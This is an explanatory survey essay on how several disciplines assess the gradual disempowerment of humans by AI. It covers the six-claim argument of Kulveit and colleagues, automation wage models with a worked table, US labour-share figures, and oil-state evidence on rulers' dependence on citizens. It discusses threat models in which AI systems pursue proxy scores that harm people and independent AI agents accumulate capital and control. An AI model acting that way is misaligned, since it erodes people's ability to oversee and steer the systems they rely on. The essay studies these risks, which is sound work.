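# How several disciplines assess the loss of human agency to AI

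## What human agency loss means and who assesses it

Human agency is the capacity of people, individually or together, to set goals and influence what happens in line with those goals. A person uses it when she decides to become a nurse and then trains for it. A town uses it when its residents decide they want a library, vote to fund it and get it built. Agency loss is a decline in that capacity. Some researchers think AI could cause such a loss across whole societies, without any machine seizing power, as firms, governments and households gradually hand over work and decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the name for this hypothesis, under which the loss could become permanent.

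Nobody has observed that end state, and reaching it would involve markets, governments and customs. Economists, political scientists, sociologists, anthropologists, biologists and complex systems researchers each have part of the evidence.

In an imaginary town, the finance office has an AI system draft the annual budget. The system forecasts revenue, ranks the roads by their state of repair and proposes a sum for each service. The elected council asks a few questions and approves the draft, in most years without changes. According to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026), some researchers fear that people will end up as thoughtless "approvers", and these councillors seem to fit that description. But their vote doesn't show whether they have lost agency, because they may approve the draft because they like it or because they no longer know how to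 write another one. Agency is a capacity, so the test is whether the council could get a different budget if it wanted one. For example, it would have to notice that the draft had left out the library, find the money for it and make the change last.

### Agency, welfare, autonomy and control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) develops a very similar idea, which it calls control and defines as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. The paper lists four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and revise them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. And the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole. The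 council could fail on any of these separately. For example, it might still want a library but know the town's finances only from reports that the same AI system writes, or it might have good information but only one evening to act on it.

This account covers individuals, organised groups and humanity as a whole. Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, likewise hold in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that an organised group can consist of agents and also be an agent itself. A group's agency therefore differs from the sum of its members' abilities. Seven capable councillors have little agency as a group if they cannot agree on a budget. A council that can balance the town's books also gives influence to a resident who could never do so alone.

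Chin and colleagues add that control always depends on who has it and at what level. The council may still control the tax rate after it has lost control of the individual items. Influence that one group loses may also pass to another group of people. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, imagined people delegating their decisions to tools from the two leading AI companies, which would increase the influence of the companies' owners. If the town bought its system from such a company, the influence its residents lost could pass to those owners. *Human empowerment in an AI society* distinguishes this concentration of power from two other outcomes. In one, every actor is stuck in a situation that none of them wanted, as in an arms race. In the other, human influence in general stops shaping the future. Gradual disempowerment,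 strictly understood, is a claim about people in general.

Losing agency is also different from losing welfare. If the AI drafts leave the town with smoother roads and lower taxes, the residents are better off, but they may still have less say than before. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that this matters because agency is the capacity through which people set and pursue everything else they value. He adds that losing it might feel like a convenience, in which case surveys of public satisfaction would be a poor way to detect it. A reader who cares only about welfare can answer that people have always delegated to accountants and doctors and have mostly done well out of it. The definition of agency loss does not settle that argument, because it covers whether a capacity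 has fallen and not how bad the fall is.

Autonomy, in the sense of acting without outside control, is narrower than agency. Chai and Railton describe agency along seven dimensions: representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all of these more or less independently. Autonomy is only the last of these. A town that refuses all outside help is very independent but may get very little done. If it shared a water system with its neighbours, it would give up some independence but could promise its residents clean water. The expert survey combines agency and autonomy in one category, "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers the delegation of key decisions, feelings of disempowerment and cognitive decline. A high rating for that category would not show which of these the respondents meant.

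Much of the writing on AI risk uses "loss of control" to mean a failure to constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues argue that this conflates whether people control the system with whether they can still influence the world in the ways they want. The council may be unable to produce a budget without its system, even if it is free to switch the system off at any time and the system follows every instruction. On their account, disruption by AI is enough to make people lose control, even if no AI system gains any.

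### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues published their argument in January 2025 as a chain of six claims.

They say that economies, states and other large social systems are currently "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want, but that nothing inherent in these systems guarantees it.

The second claim is that people keep these systems aligned through explicit and implicit influence. Explicit influence is deliberate steering, such as voting out a mayor, striking or boycotting. Implicit influence comes from a system's dependence on people's labour, taxes, compliance or attention. For example, a mayor may keep the schools decent because families would otherwise leave and take their taxes with them, or drop a plan because the clerks would be slow to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence may matter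 more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

Third, if social systems come to need human labour and thought less, both kinds of influence weaken. If the town now drew most of its revenue from a data centre and software did the clerks' work, the mayor would lose little revenue when families left, and a clerks' strike would not disrupt the town's services. The paper's historical analogy is a state that lives on oil revenue and can therefore neglect its citizens.

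The fourth claim is that where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. If the town's grants depend on a single efficiency score, an AI drafter could do more than any treasurer to raise the score in ways that harm services the score leaves out.

Fifth, the systems depend on one another, so problems in one can cause problems in another. For example, economic power shapes policy, which then increases that economic power.

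The last claim is that if these systems drift away from human interests together, people will probably be disempowered. They would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and perhaps eventually unable to keep themselves alive. The paper calls this an existential catastrophe, meaning an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. It can happen without anyone planning it, as each firm, ministry and household follows its own incentives.

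Support for the six claims is uneven. The paper cites American figures to show that the economy now depends on people: labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. These figures show that people are on both sides of most transactions, but not that this is why the economy serves people, which the argument assumes. The oil states are at least a precedent for the third claim. The sixth claim has no precedent, although the conclusion that the decline would be permanent depends on it.

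One objection is that people would notice the loss of agency and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would turn to the state and public opinion for help against economic pressure, but that both would be under similar pressure, and that competitors would displace anyone who held back. This reply depends on how strongly the sectors influence one another, and sociological critics doubt that institutions and organised groups would resist so little.

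The chain also changes subject at its sixth claim. The first five claims are mostly about alignment, which the paper defines as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, but the sixth is about disempowerment, which concerns influence. People can lose influence over a system that still gives them what they want. For example, a town could keep receiving excellent budgets long after its residents had lost any means of changing them.

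The paper addresses this case by distinguishing two degrees of loss, relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Labour's share of income might fall towards zero while people live comfortably on capital income or state payments, and elections might continue while AI systems write and apply most of the law. For culture, the paper draws a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. For example, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable even though the economy looks rich.

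In the town, residents are relatively disempowered when the budget is good but none of them can change it. Their disempowerment would become absolute if the water went to the data centre and they had no way to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each condition could arise, but they do not show that relative disempowerment must lead to absolute disempowerment. An assessor has to estimate the probability of that step separately.

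### Why the question crosses disciplines

Kulveit and colleagues call the task of understanding these risks "highly interdisciplinary" because the danger may come from interactions between systems that no one field studies together. They list economics, political science, sociology, cultural studies, complex systems, anthropology and institutional theory as examples of relevant fields.

The argument draws on biology, though the list omits it. Their account of culture follows Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's work on cultural evolution, treating ideas and practices as variants that compete and spread. On that view, harmful customs have had a natural limit, since a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems could keep a custom going without human hosts, that limit would no longer hold. Whether this inference is sound depends on how selection works, which biologists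 know more about than economists do.

Researchers in different fields can also assess the same event differently. Suppose AI takes most of the town's jobs and the government replaces the lost wages with a monthly payment. An economist who measures household income may consider the problem solved. A political scientist may see a new problem, because residents who once supported the government with their taxes now depend on it for their living.

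### What a risk assessment has to supply

A risk assessment starts with a plausible story, but the assessor must also specify the outcome, the pathway to it, its likelihood and severity, whether people could reverse it, and how uncertain these judgements are.

Anyone estimating the probability of "agency loss" needs to specify whose agency is lost, over which decisions, and compared with what. The term could cover both a council that no longer checks the sums in its budget and a country whose voters can no longer change its government, and a single probability cannot describe both.

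*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful requirement for assessing the pathway. An account of how an AI model behaves is often not enough, and the assessor has to connect AI systems with the people, institutions, infrastructure and incentives around them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains one worked pathway for gradual loss of control, in which capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from paid work, and they can then no longer afford what they need to survive. The model helps show why prevention is awkward, because most people want the capability it starts with, and much of the risk management has to come later, in how society absorbs the technology and provides for those it displaces. But the pathway covers only absolute disempowerment through lost wages, so it leaves out cases like the prosperous town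 whose residents can't change its budget.

Likelihood means a probability over a stated period and under stated assumptions. An estimate that assumes AI will become able to do nearly all human work cannot be compared directly with one that includes the chance that it never will. Severity is straightforward to assess for absolute disempowerment, but for relative disempowerment it depends on how much agency is worth apart from welfare, which more data will not settle.

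The hypothesis most needs support for its claim that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that neither severe harm nor a temporary loss of control establishes permanence; someone who claims a permanent loss has to explain why realistic means of restoring agency would disappear for good. Boudreaux, in Transcend's *Will We Know if Artificial Intelligence Takes Over?*, gives three possible reasons. AI systems already in charge would have to hand power back and might not; people might have lost the skills to take it back; and removing AI from many decision-making structures at once would be costly and complicated. The point about skills has support from Margaret Mitchell, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it and come to rely on the system that replaced them.

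For a single town, none of these obstacles looks permanent, because the council can advertise for a treasurer. The advertisement will fail only if most other towns have also delegated the job and nobody trains treasurers any more. Reversibility therefore depends on how many places delegate and whether some of them maintain the skill.

An assessor should distinguish between several sources of uncertainty. Two experts may disagree because they expect different things to happen, or because one means relative disempowerment and the other means absolute disempowerment. Averaging their answers would hide why they disagree.

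### Who does the work

No published assessment appears to combine economics, political science, sociology, anthropology, biology and complex systems science. The existing work is narrower, and people who study AI have done much of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists its six authors' affiliations with AI research groups, universities, a forecasting platform and a British research funding agency, but no social-science department. At RAND, Boudreaux worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon on a model of how AI could erode agency in group decisions. Mrinank Sharma, then at the AI company Anthropic, led a study of 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude, as NDTV's *What Mrinak Sharma Was Working On Before Quitting Anthropic* reports. Chai and Railton's paper grew out of a Michigan seminar with a wider membership, including historians, psychologists and scholars of public policy. It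 examines what agency is and what risks AI agents create, but does not estimate the risk of losing human agency across society.

The disciplines come closest to sharing a meeting place in a series of workshops on the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. The first took place on 14 July 2025 alongside ICML, a machine-learning conference. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, lists the organisers as David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who all co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, gave the aim as safeguarding human interests after AI surpasses human abilities. The plan was to draw on political theory, economics, history, cooperative AI and mechanism design, the study of rules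 that lead self-interested parties to a desired result. One of the workshop's questions was what empirical evidence could show which trajectory the world is on.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes told the workshop that technological competition can pressure states to reduce the protections they give their own citizens. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, challenged this with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. A legal scholar spoke about corporations, and Tianyi Qiu presented empirical work on how the output of language models feeds back into what people write and believe. Most of the other speakers came from AI research or policy organisations.

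In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that still no one had proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI, and that the best plan seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, and he worried that the event would make it look as if experts had the problem under control. This is the judgement of one organiser, who had already argued in print that the danger is real. It is good evidence that the field is young, but weak evidence of how probable disempowerment is, since societies could manage without an agreed plan.

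*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* states the organisers' two assumptions for the second workshop, on 3 December 2025 in San Diego: AI will eventually be transformative, and people will be able to control or align it. These assumptions exclude the scenario of a hostile machine, leaving participants to discuss economics, culture and governance. Any estimate based on such discussions is conditional on both assumptions.

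The organisers scheduled a third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley, on political economy, the role of AI in society, and cultural and moral change. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement, invited people from machine learning, economics, political science and sociology. The two earlier announcements did not name sociology, and none of the three names anthropology or biology, although the Berkeley speakers included Michael Muthukrishna on cultural evolution and alignment.

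## Economics: human labour, income and control over production

The argument for gradual disempowerment relies on the prediction that production will need much less human work. Economists have long studied machines that replace workers, and their models show how this affects wages and the division of income. These models do not include influence, so the claim that people who lose wages also lose agency needs a separate argument.

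Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2018 that AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including any new work they might move on to. Korinek and Stiglitz call this "worker-replacing technological change", and it would not necessarily lower wages from the start.

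### Why wages can rise while labour's share falls

In a task-based model, production consists of many tasks, and either people or machines do each one. Capital, which here means machines, buildings and software, does a share b of the tasks. Labour does the remaining share, 1−b. Automation raises b. In the simplest version, output is

Y = (K/b)^b × (L/(1−b))^(1−b)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The fraction K/b shows how thickly capital is spread over the automated tasks, and L/(1−b) does the same for labour and the human tasks. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, which works out at (1−b)Y/L. Labour's share of all income is then 1−b.

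Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital and one unit of labour, and that a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour in an automated task.

| Share of tasks automated (b) | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 65.7 | 13.1 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 96.9 | 4.8 | 5% |

Automation raises the wage by using plentiful capital for more tasks, which increases output and makes labour more valuable. It also lowers the wage by crowding people into fewer tasks, where an extra worker adds less. The wage climbs to about 14 when machines do roughly 72% of the tasks, then falls as the crowding outweighs the gain in output. At b = 0.99 the wage is down to 1, the same as a unit of capital earns, and firms gain nothing by automating further.

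More capital would raise the wage again. With 95% of tasks automated, the economy would need about 286 units of capital instead of 100 to bring the wage back to 13.1.

Whether workers appear to gain or lose therefore depends on the indicator. Wages would rise until machines did almost three-quarters of the tasks, but labour's share of income would fall from the beginning.

More complex recent models give similar results. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses nearly the same formula and concludes that automation raises output but could raise or lower wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that, under its main assumptions, wages rise but labour's share of income falls, because output grows faster than pay. If AI could replace labour perfectly, wages would fall as well.

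Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that rich countries are still on the rising side of the curve. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per unit of labour. In the example above, that share is about 28%. They estimate that labour's actual share is above the wage-maximising level in the United States and the eleven other industrialised countries they examined, so further automation should raise average wages. They also estimate that the fall in labour's share accounts for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

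The estimates are less secure than the proof. The formula behind them contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in money, so the answer changes if one counts capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, even though the choice of unit should not affect anybody's wage. The estimates also describe the economy of recent decades, which was far from fully automated. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that they would expect lower wages if firms have used their market power to reduce labour's share.

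### Scenarios for full or nearly full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computation a machine needs to perform them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. More of one task cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. Households save part of their income, which adds to capital. Wages then depend on a race between automation, which eventually makes labour abundant, and saving, which makes it scarce again.

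Their simulations all start with labour earning 66% of income, and differ mainly in their assumptions about how complex human work can be. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, this complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely, and wages rise at roughly the same rate.

In the baseline AGI scenario, the complexity of human work has an upper limit, which machines reach after 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before that point, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. In a more aggressive version, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In the remaining scenario, AI quickly automates a large part of work, but humans keep doing a long tail of tasks, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but they recover around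 the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

The 5 and 20 years are assumptions, which Korinek and Suh took from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. The simulations show that the results depend heavily on the hardest tasks, which economists know least about. They also show that a fall in wages reveals little about whether the fall is permanent. In the fifth year, an observer would see wages collapse in both the aggressive scenario and the one with a recovery, and could not tell from wages alone which scenario the economy was in.

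Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power (compute), and that compute will keep growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not. In his model, machines end up doing bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, because relying only on a fixed number of people would hold back growth. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but nobody will pay them more than the compute needed to replace them would cost. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income tends towards zero.

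Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Any group of workers could in principle cut itself off and produce things the old way, so in a competitive market they must earn at least what they would by doing so. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no compute, while Korinek and Suh measure the fall from a peak that wages reached with the help of plentiful capital. The worked example shows both results, since the wage is 1 when nothing is automated, rises to 14 and then returns to 1.

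Even Restrepo's guarantee depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or energy, the workers who cut themselves off have to compete with the AI economy for those resources. Korinek and Suh add such a fixed resource to their business-as-usual scenario. Wages then peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years, although some tasks always remain for people. This is the economic basis for absolute disempowerment. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

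The speed of the change also affects how well people can respond to it. Restrepo finds that when compute limits automation, total wages rise throughout the transition and workers move gradually to other tasks. When compute is plentiful and the limit is finding the right algorithm, a single advance can take away much of an occupation's income at once.

### What the labour market shows so far

American figures for 2026 show pay rising while labour's share of output falls. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports preliminary official data for businesses outside farming. Workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, while their hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year after inflation. *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, shows that the labour share fell over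 the year by 1.6% of its earlier level, which is less than one percentage point.

Small movements in this series should be treated with caution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had earlier announced a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026), but later described 53.0% as the lowest on record, so it had presumably revised the earlier figure upwards. The 53.0% figure also can't be compared with the figure of around 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, because theirs covers the whole economy.

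Labour's share of American GDP began to fall long before current AI systems existed. Autor and Kausik report that it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They list technology, globalisation, changing market structure, weaker unions and demographic change as explanations that economists have proposed. AI may have added to the decline since then, but the overall share does not show by how much.

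Other totals show no sign of mass displacement. According to The Tribune, hours worked rose at an annual rate of 0.1% in the third quarter while output grew at 3.7%. In September employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million, and there were about 7.5 million job openings. These figures are consistent with AI making workers more productive, but also with productivity rising for other reasons.

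National totals could still hide losses among particular groups, such as young people entering occupations where AI handles beginners' tasks. To detect an effect of AI, economists have to compare firms that have adopted it with similar firms that have not, and young recruits in occupations exposed to AI with those in other occupations. Even a clear gap might not be caused by AI, since firms that adopt it early may already have been growing faster, and an industry may cut junior hiring because its sales are weak. Expectations could also produce a gap before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms and individuals may stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which would make the switch to AI more likely.

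### From lost wages to lost agency

Even if labour's share of income does fall almost to zero, people might still control production because they own it. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument unconvincing for this reason. He argues that human labour may lose its value, but people would by default keep owning capital that brings in a large income. He adds that these owners would be a small fraction of humanity.

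Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* describes an argument that AI would freeze existing inequality. If AI does all the work, nobody can get rich by working or founding a company, and if everybody has an equally good AI investment adviser, every fortune grows at the same rate. Humanity as a whole would then keep control of the economy, but most individuals would have no share in it and no way to gain one.

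Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even the owners of capital would stay in control. He compares them with the landed aristocracy, which owned most capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began but had become a minor force within 100 to 200 years. Factories and railways grew far more valuable than farmland, and most of the gains went to newcomers. Landowners could not have bought a share of every new business, just as investors today cannot buy into every start-up. Even if newcomers capture only 1% of the total in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds, and Millidge thinks that established owners have in practice kept less than half of the value.

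The aristocrats, however, lost out to other people. Humanity would lose in the same way only if AI systems kept what they earned and invested it for themselves. Millidge assumes independent AI agents that do this, but concedes that companies have little direct economic reason to build them. If the law never allowed software to own anything, dilution would only move wealth from some people to others.

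Millidge's point about management is harder to answer. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and they rarely do more than prevent the worst abuses. If AI systems ran companies faster than any owner could follow, people could legally own the whole economy but have very little control over it. Millidge expects people to live better than they do now while this happens, so their disempowerment would be relative.

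Governments could also spread the income from AI more widely. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Autor and Kausik note that mineral-rich countries often have a low labour share, great inequality and a poor record of democratic freedom, but that Norway invests its oil profits in a public fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so it is better evidence that voters can keep control of such income than that people without power could obtain it. Political scientists also disagree about how responsive a state would be once it no longer taxed people's work.

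Another possible safeguard is that machines never master certain essential tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's long-run results, machines take over tasks at a moderate pace and labour's share of income tends towards 100%, because the few tasks left to humans limit total output. People doing those tasks would have great bargaining power, but there might not be many of them. When Korinek and Suh allow workers to differ in skill, an ever smaller group can earn ever more while everyone else earns no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Restrepo rules this safeguard out by assuming that AI can do any task with enough compute. Economic theory cannot settle this disagreement because it is about technology.

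People may also prefer that humans do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of them, wages could keep growing even when machines were able to do everything. Restrepo also expects people to keep working in live performance and hospitality, but at wages that do not rise with the economy. For agency, the kind of job matters as much as the number of jobs, because a judge makes decisions that others have to follow, while a musician may earn a good living but could not halt production by refusing to play.

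A government could slow automation. Korinek and Suh simulate such a policy starting in the fourteenth year of their baseline AGI scenario, and find that wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually it amounts to almost all the output the economy could have had. Any country that slowed automation alone would also face competitors that did not.

### Income and influence

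Restrepo ends by observing that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in a world with AGI nobody would miss them. In the simple model, withdrawing half the labour would cut output by 38% when machines do 30% of the tasks, but by only about 3% when they do 95%. The wage is almost the same in the two cases, at 5.1 and 4.8. Workers could therefore lose nearly all their power to reduce output by striking while their pay hardly changed.

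The economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned in his essay *The Turing Trap* (2022) that human-like AI can push development towards replacing people instead of assisting them, which reduces their bargaining power. This summary of the essay comes from Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026).

Labour's share of income is a closer guide than the wage to the implicit influence workers have because they can withdraw their labour. In the simple model, the smaller the share, the less a withdrawal matters. But where tasks depend strongly on one another, a few technicians who earn a tiny share of national income could stop production. An index that used labour's share as a proxy for agency would miss their influence.

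People also influence the economy by spending, since firms make what customers will pay for. That influence depends on their share of total spending as well as the amount they spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to control a growing share of economic resources and to make more of the decisions about how to use them. Households could then be richer than ever while most production served other purposes. They could still buy comfortable houses and good medical care, but they would have less say over what the rest of the economy produced.

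Korinek and Suh's main model cannot represent these differences, because one representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, that household still receives all of the growing output. Real households own very different amounts of capital, and ownership is only one of the ways they affect what happens.

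## Political science: why states depend on their citizens

People who earn little from work and own little capital could still influence the economy by voting for a government that taxes the owners of capital and shares out the money. Whether they could count on such a government depends on why rulers respond to citizens. One influential answer is that rulers need things from citizens and must give something in return. If that is right, AI that supplies those things could weaken citizens' position even if they keep the right to vote.

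### The bargain between rulers and citizens

Kulveit and colleagues take this answer from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly and the political scientist Margaret Levi. In this account, a ruler with rivals needs money for an army, and farmers and merchants have it. The ruler can send soldiers to take the money, but soldiers are expensive, and people who expect a raid hide their grain, move away or revolt. Making a deal is often cheaper. The ruler might let an assembly approve taxes, or set up courts that protect property, and in return people pay without soldiers having to collect the money. A ruler who later breaks the deal can expect to collect less.

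The same reasoning applies to other things a state needs, such as motivated soldiers and workers who can read. Tilly argued in 1990 that this reliance on citizens was a key reason why states became more inclusive and responsive, and Kulveit and colleagues think it helps explain mass schooling and wider political rights. Levi argued in 1988 that even basic functions, such as collecting taxes and keeping order, depend on most people complying voluntarily. Autocrats depend on citizens less, but they still need people to staff their police, and they have to fear an uprising or a coup. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which Kulveit and colleagues see as a substantial cause of the transition to democracy two generations later.

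On this account, citizens have leverage because the ruler loses something when they refuse to cooperate. Suppose citizens supply 80% of a state's revenue in equal amounts. If a quarter of them stop paying, the state loses 20% of its revenue. If citizens supply only 10%, the same refusal reduces revenue by 2.5%, which the state could probably ignore.

Scholars of state formation dispute parts of this history. Hendrik Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, treats Europe as the reference case but points out that states elsewhere formed under much more outside pressure and in much less time. The European bargain may therefore be a poor guide to how other states came to depend on their citizens. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether foreign rivalry makes rulers extract more, arguing that leaders try to get as much revenue as they can whether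 or not they face strong rivals. Even without war as the cause, this account is compatible with the bargain, since rulers who always want more revenue still have to get it from someone.

### What AI could replace

Kulveit and colleagues examine how AI could affect tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. The tax argument follows from the economic one. If AI systems do most of the work, they also generate most of the income a state can tax, and the government has less reason to keep its population skilled and productive.

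Security forces restrain a government in two ways. The government cannot antagonise them too much, or harm the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse an order, for example to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints, because the government would need fewer people to cooperate with it. They would also make it harder to organise a revolt, which is the last resort of people with no other influence.

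Officials have a less dramatic version of the same power. Somebody has to interpret each rule and apply it, and a clerk who thinks an eviction order is cruel can look for an exception. Software would apply the order the same way everywhere. Rulers may also want software for better reasons, since software that works as intended does not take bribes or build a following of its own. Citizens could therefore suffer less petty abuse but also lose some protection.

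Elected politicians might keep the formal power to legislate but rely on AI systems to propose and write laws and to explain existing ones. If the law became much more complex as a result, citizens would need AI to understand it, and oversight bodies would need AI to check it.

A state's need for its citizens can disappear gradually. A government could fund itself with taxes from data centres for decades and still need human police officers, who have parents and neighbours among the people they police. An assessor therefore has to examine each kind of dependence separately. The best historical evidence is about taxes.

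### Oil states as a precedent

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, after "rent", the economic term for income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), Hazem Beblawi defines a rentier economy as one in which rents predominate and a substantial part of them comes from abroad. Domestic rents alone are not enough, because they last only if a vigorous domestic economy pays for them.

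Beblawi edited a book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani, who distinguished allocation states, which mainly hand out money, from production states. An allocation state does not need its citizens' money, so it does not have to bargain with them over taxes. It can buy loyalty with jobs and subsidies, and pay for an army to deal with people whose loyalty it cannot buy. Writers on rentier states reverse the American revolutionary slogan to describe this as "no representation without taxation".

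The theory is difficult to test because oil countries differ from others in many other ways. A country with a long history of strong monarchs and weak parliaments might stay autocratic with or without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had mistaken the effects of such differences for an effect of resources. Those studies covered fairly short periods and relied heavily on comparisons between countries. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and models that remove lasting differences between countries, so their results depend on what happens within each country as its resource income changes. They found no systematic evidence that resource wealth harms democracy, an effect known as the "resource curse".

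Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. In most of the years the data cover, countries produced hardly any oil. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, before 1918. Four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. A few large international companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West until the late 1960s. Many governments first received the income that the theory is about in the 1970s, when they nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse contracts.

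The result changes once the model allows for a break around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers above the $100 threshold became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as countries below it. Between 1980 and 2002, countries below the threshold became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and the gap was larger with a threshold of $500. The effect remained when Andersen and Ross controlled for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in the same year, and when they moved the break to any year from 1982 to 1990.

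They also rejected another part of the earlier analysis. Haber and Menaldo had examined 53 resource-reliant countries and concluded that resources had helped democracy, or made no difference, in 45 of them. But a country that became slightly more democratic with oil might have become much more democratic without it, and countries without oil did make much more progress toward democracy.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, because the effect appears at about the time the theory predicts. But their case depends on evidence from little more than two decades, which include the end of the Cold War. That event affected some regions far more than others and may account for part of the gap. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concludes that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, but he is a party to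 the dispute.

### How far AI revenue resembles oil revenue

Oil seems to have harmed democracy only once governments received the money. AI companies are now roughly where oil companies were before the 1970s, since they receive most of the income from AI while governments still get most of their revenue from taxing people. A government that taxed AI heavily to support people who had lost their wages would move closer to being a rentier state, so redistribution could make people depend on the state instead of the labour market.

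Beblawi's condition that the money must come from abroad is harder to apply to AI. A small country that sold AI services to the world would resemble an oil exporter. A large economy would earn much of its AI income from domestic customers, so it would not be a rentier state by his definition. But he excluded domestic rents because they require a productive economy, which until now has required productive people. If machines did the producing, a government could get its income from the domestic economy without depending on its citizens.

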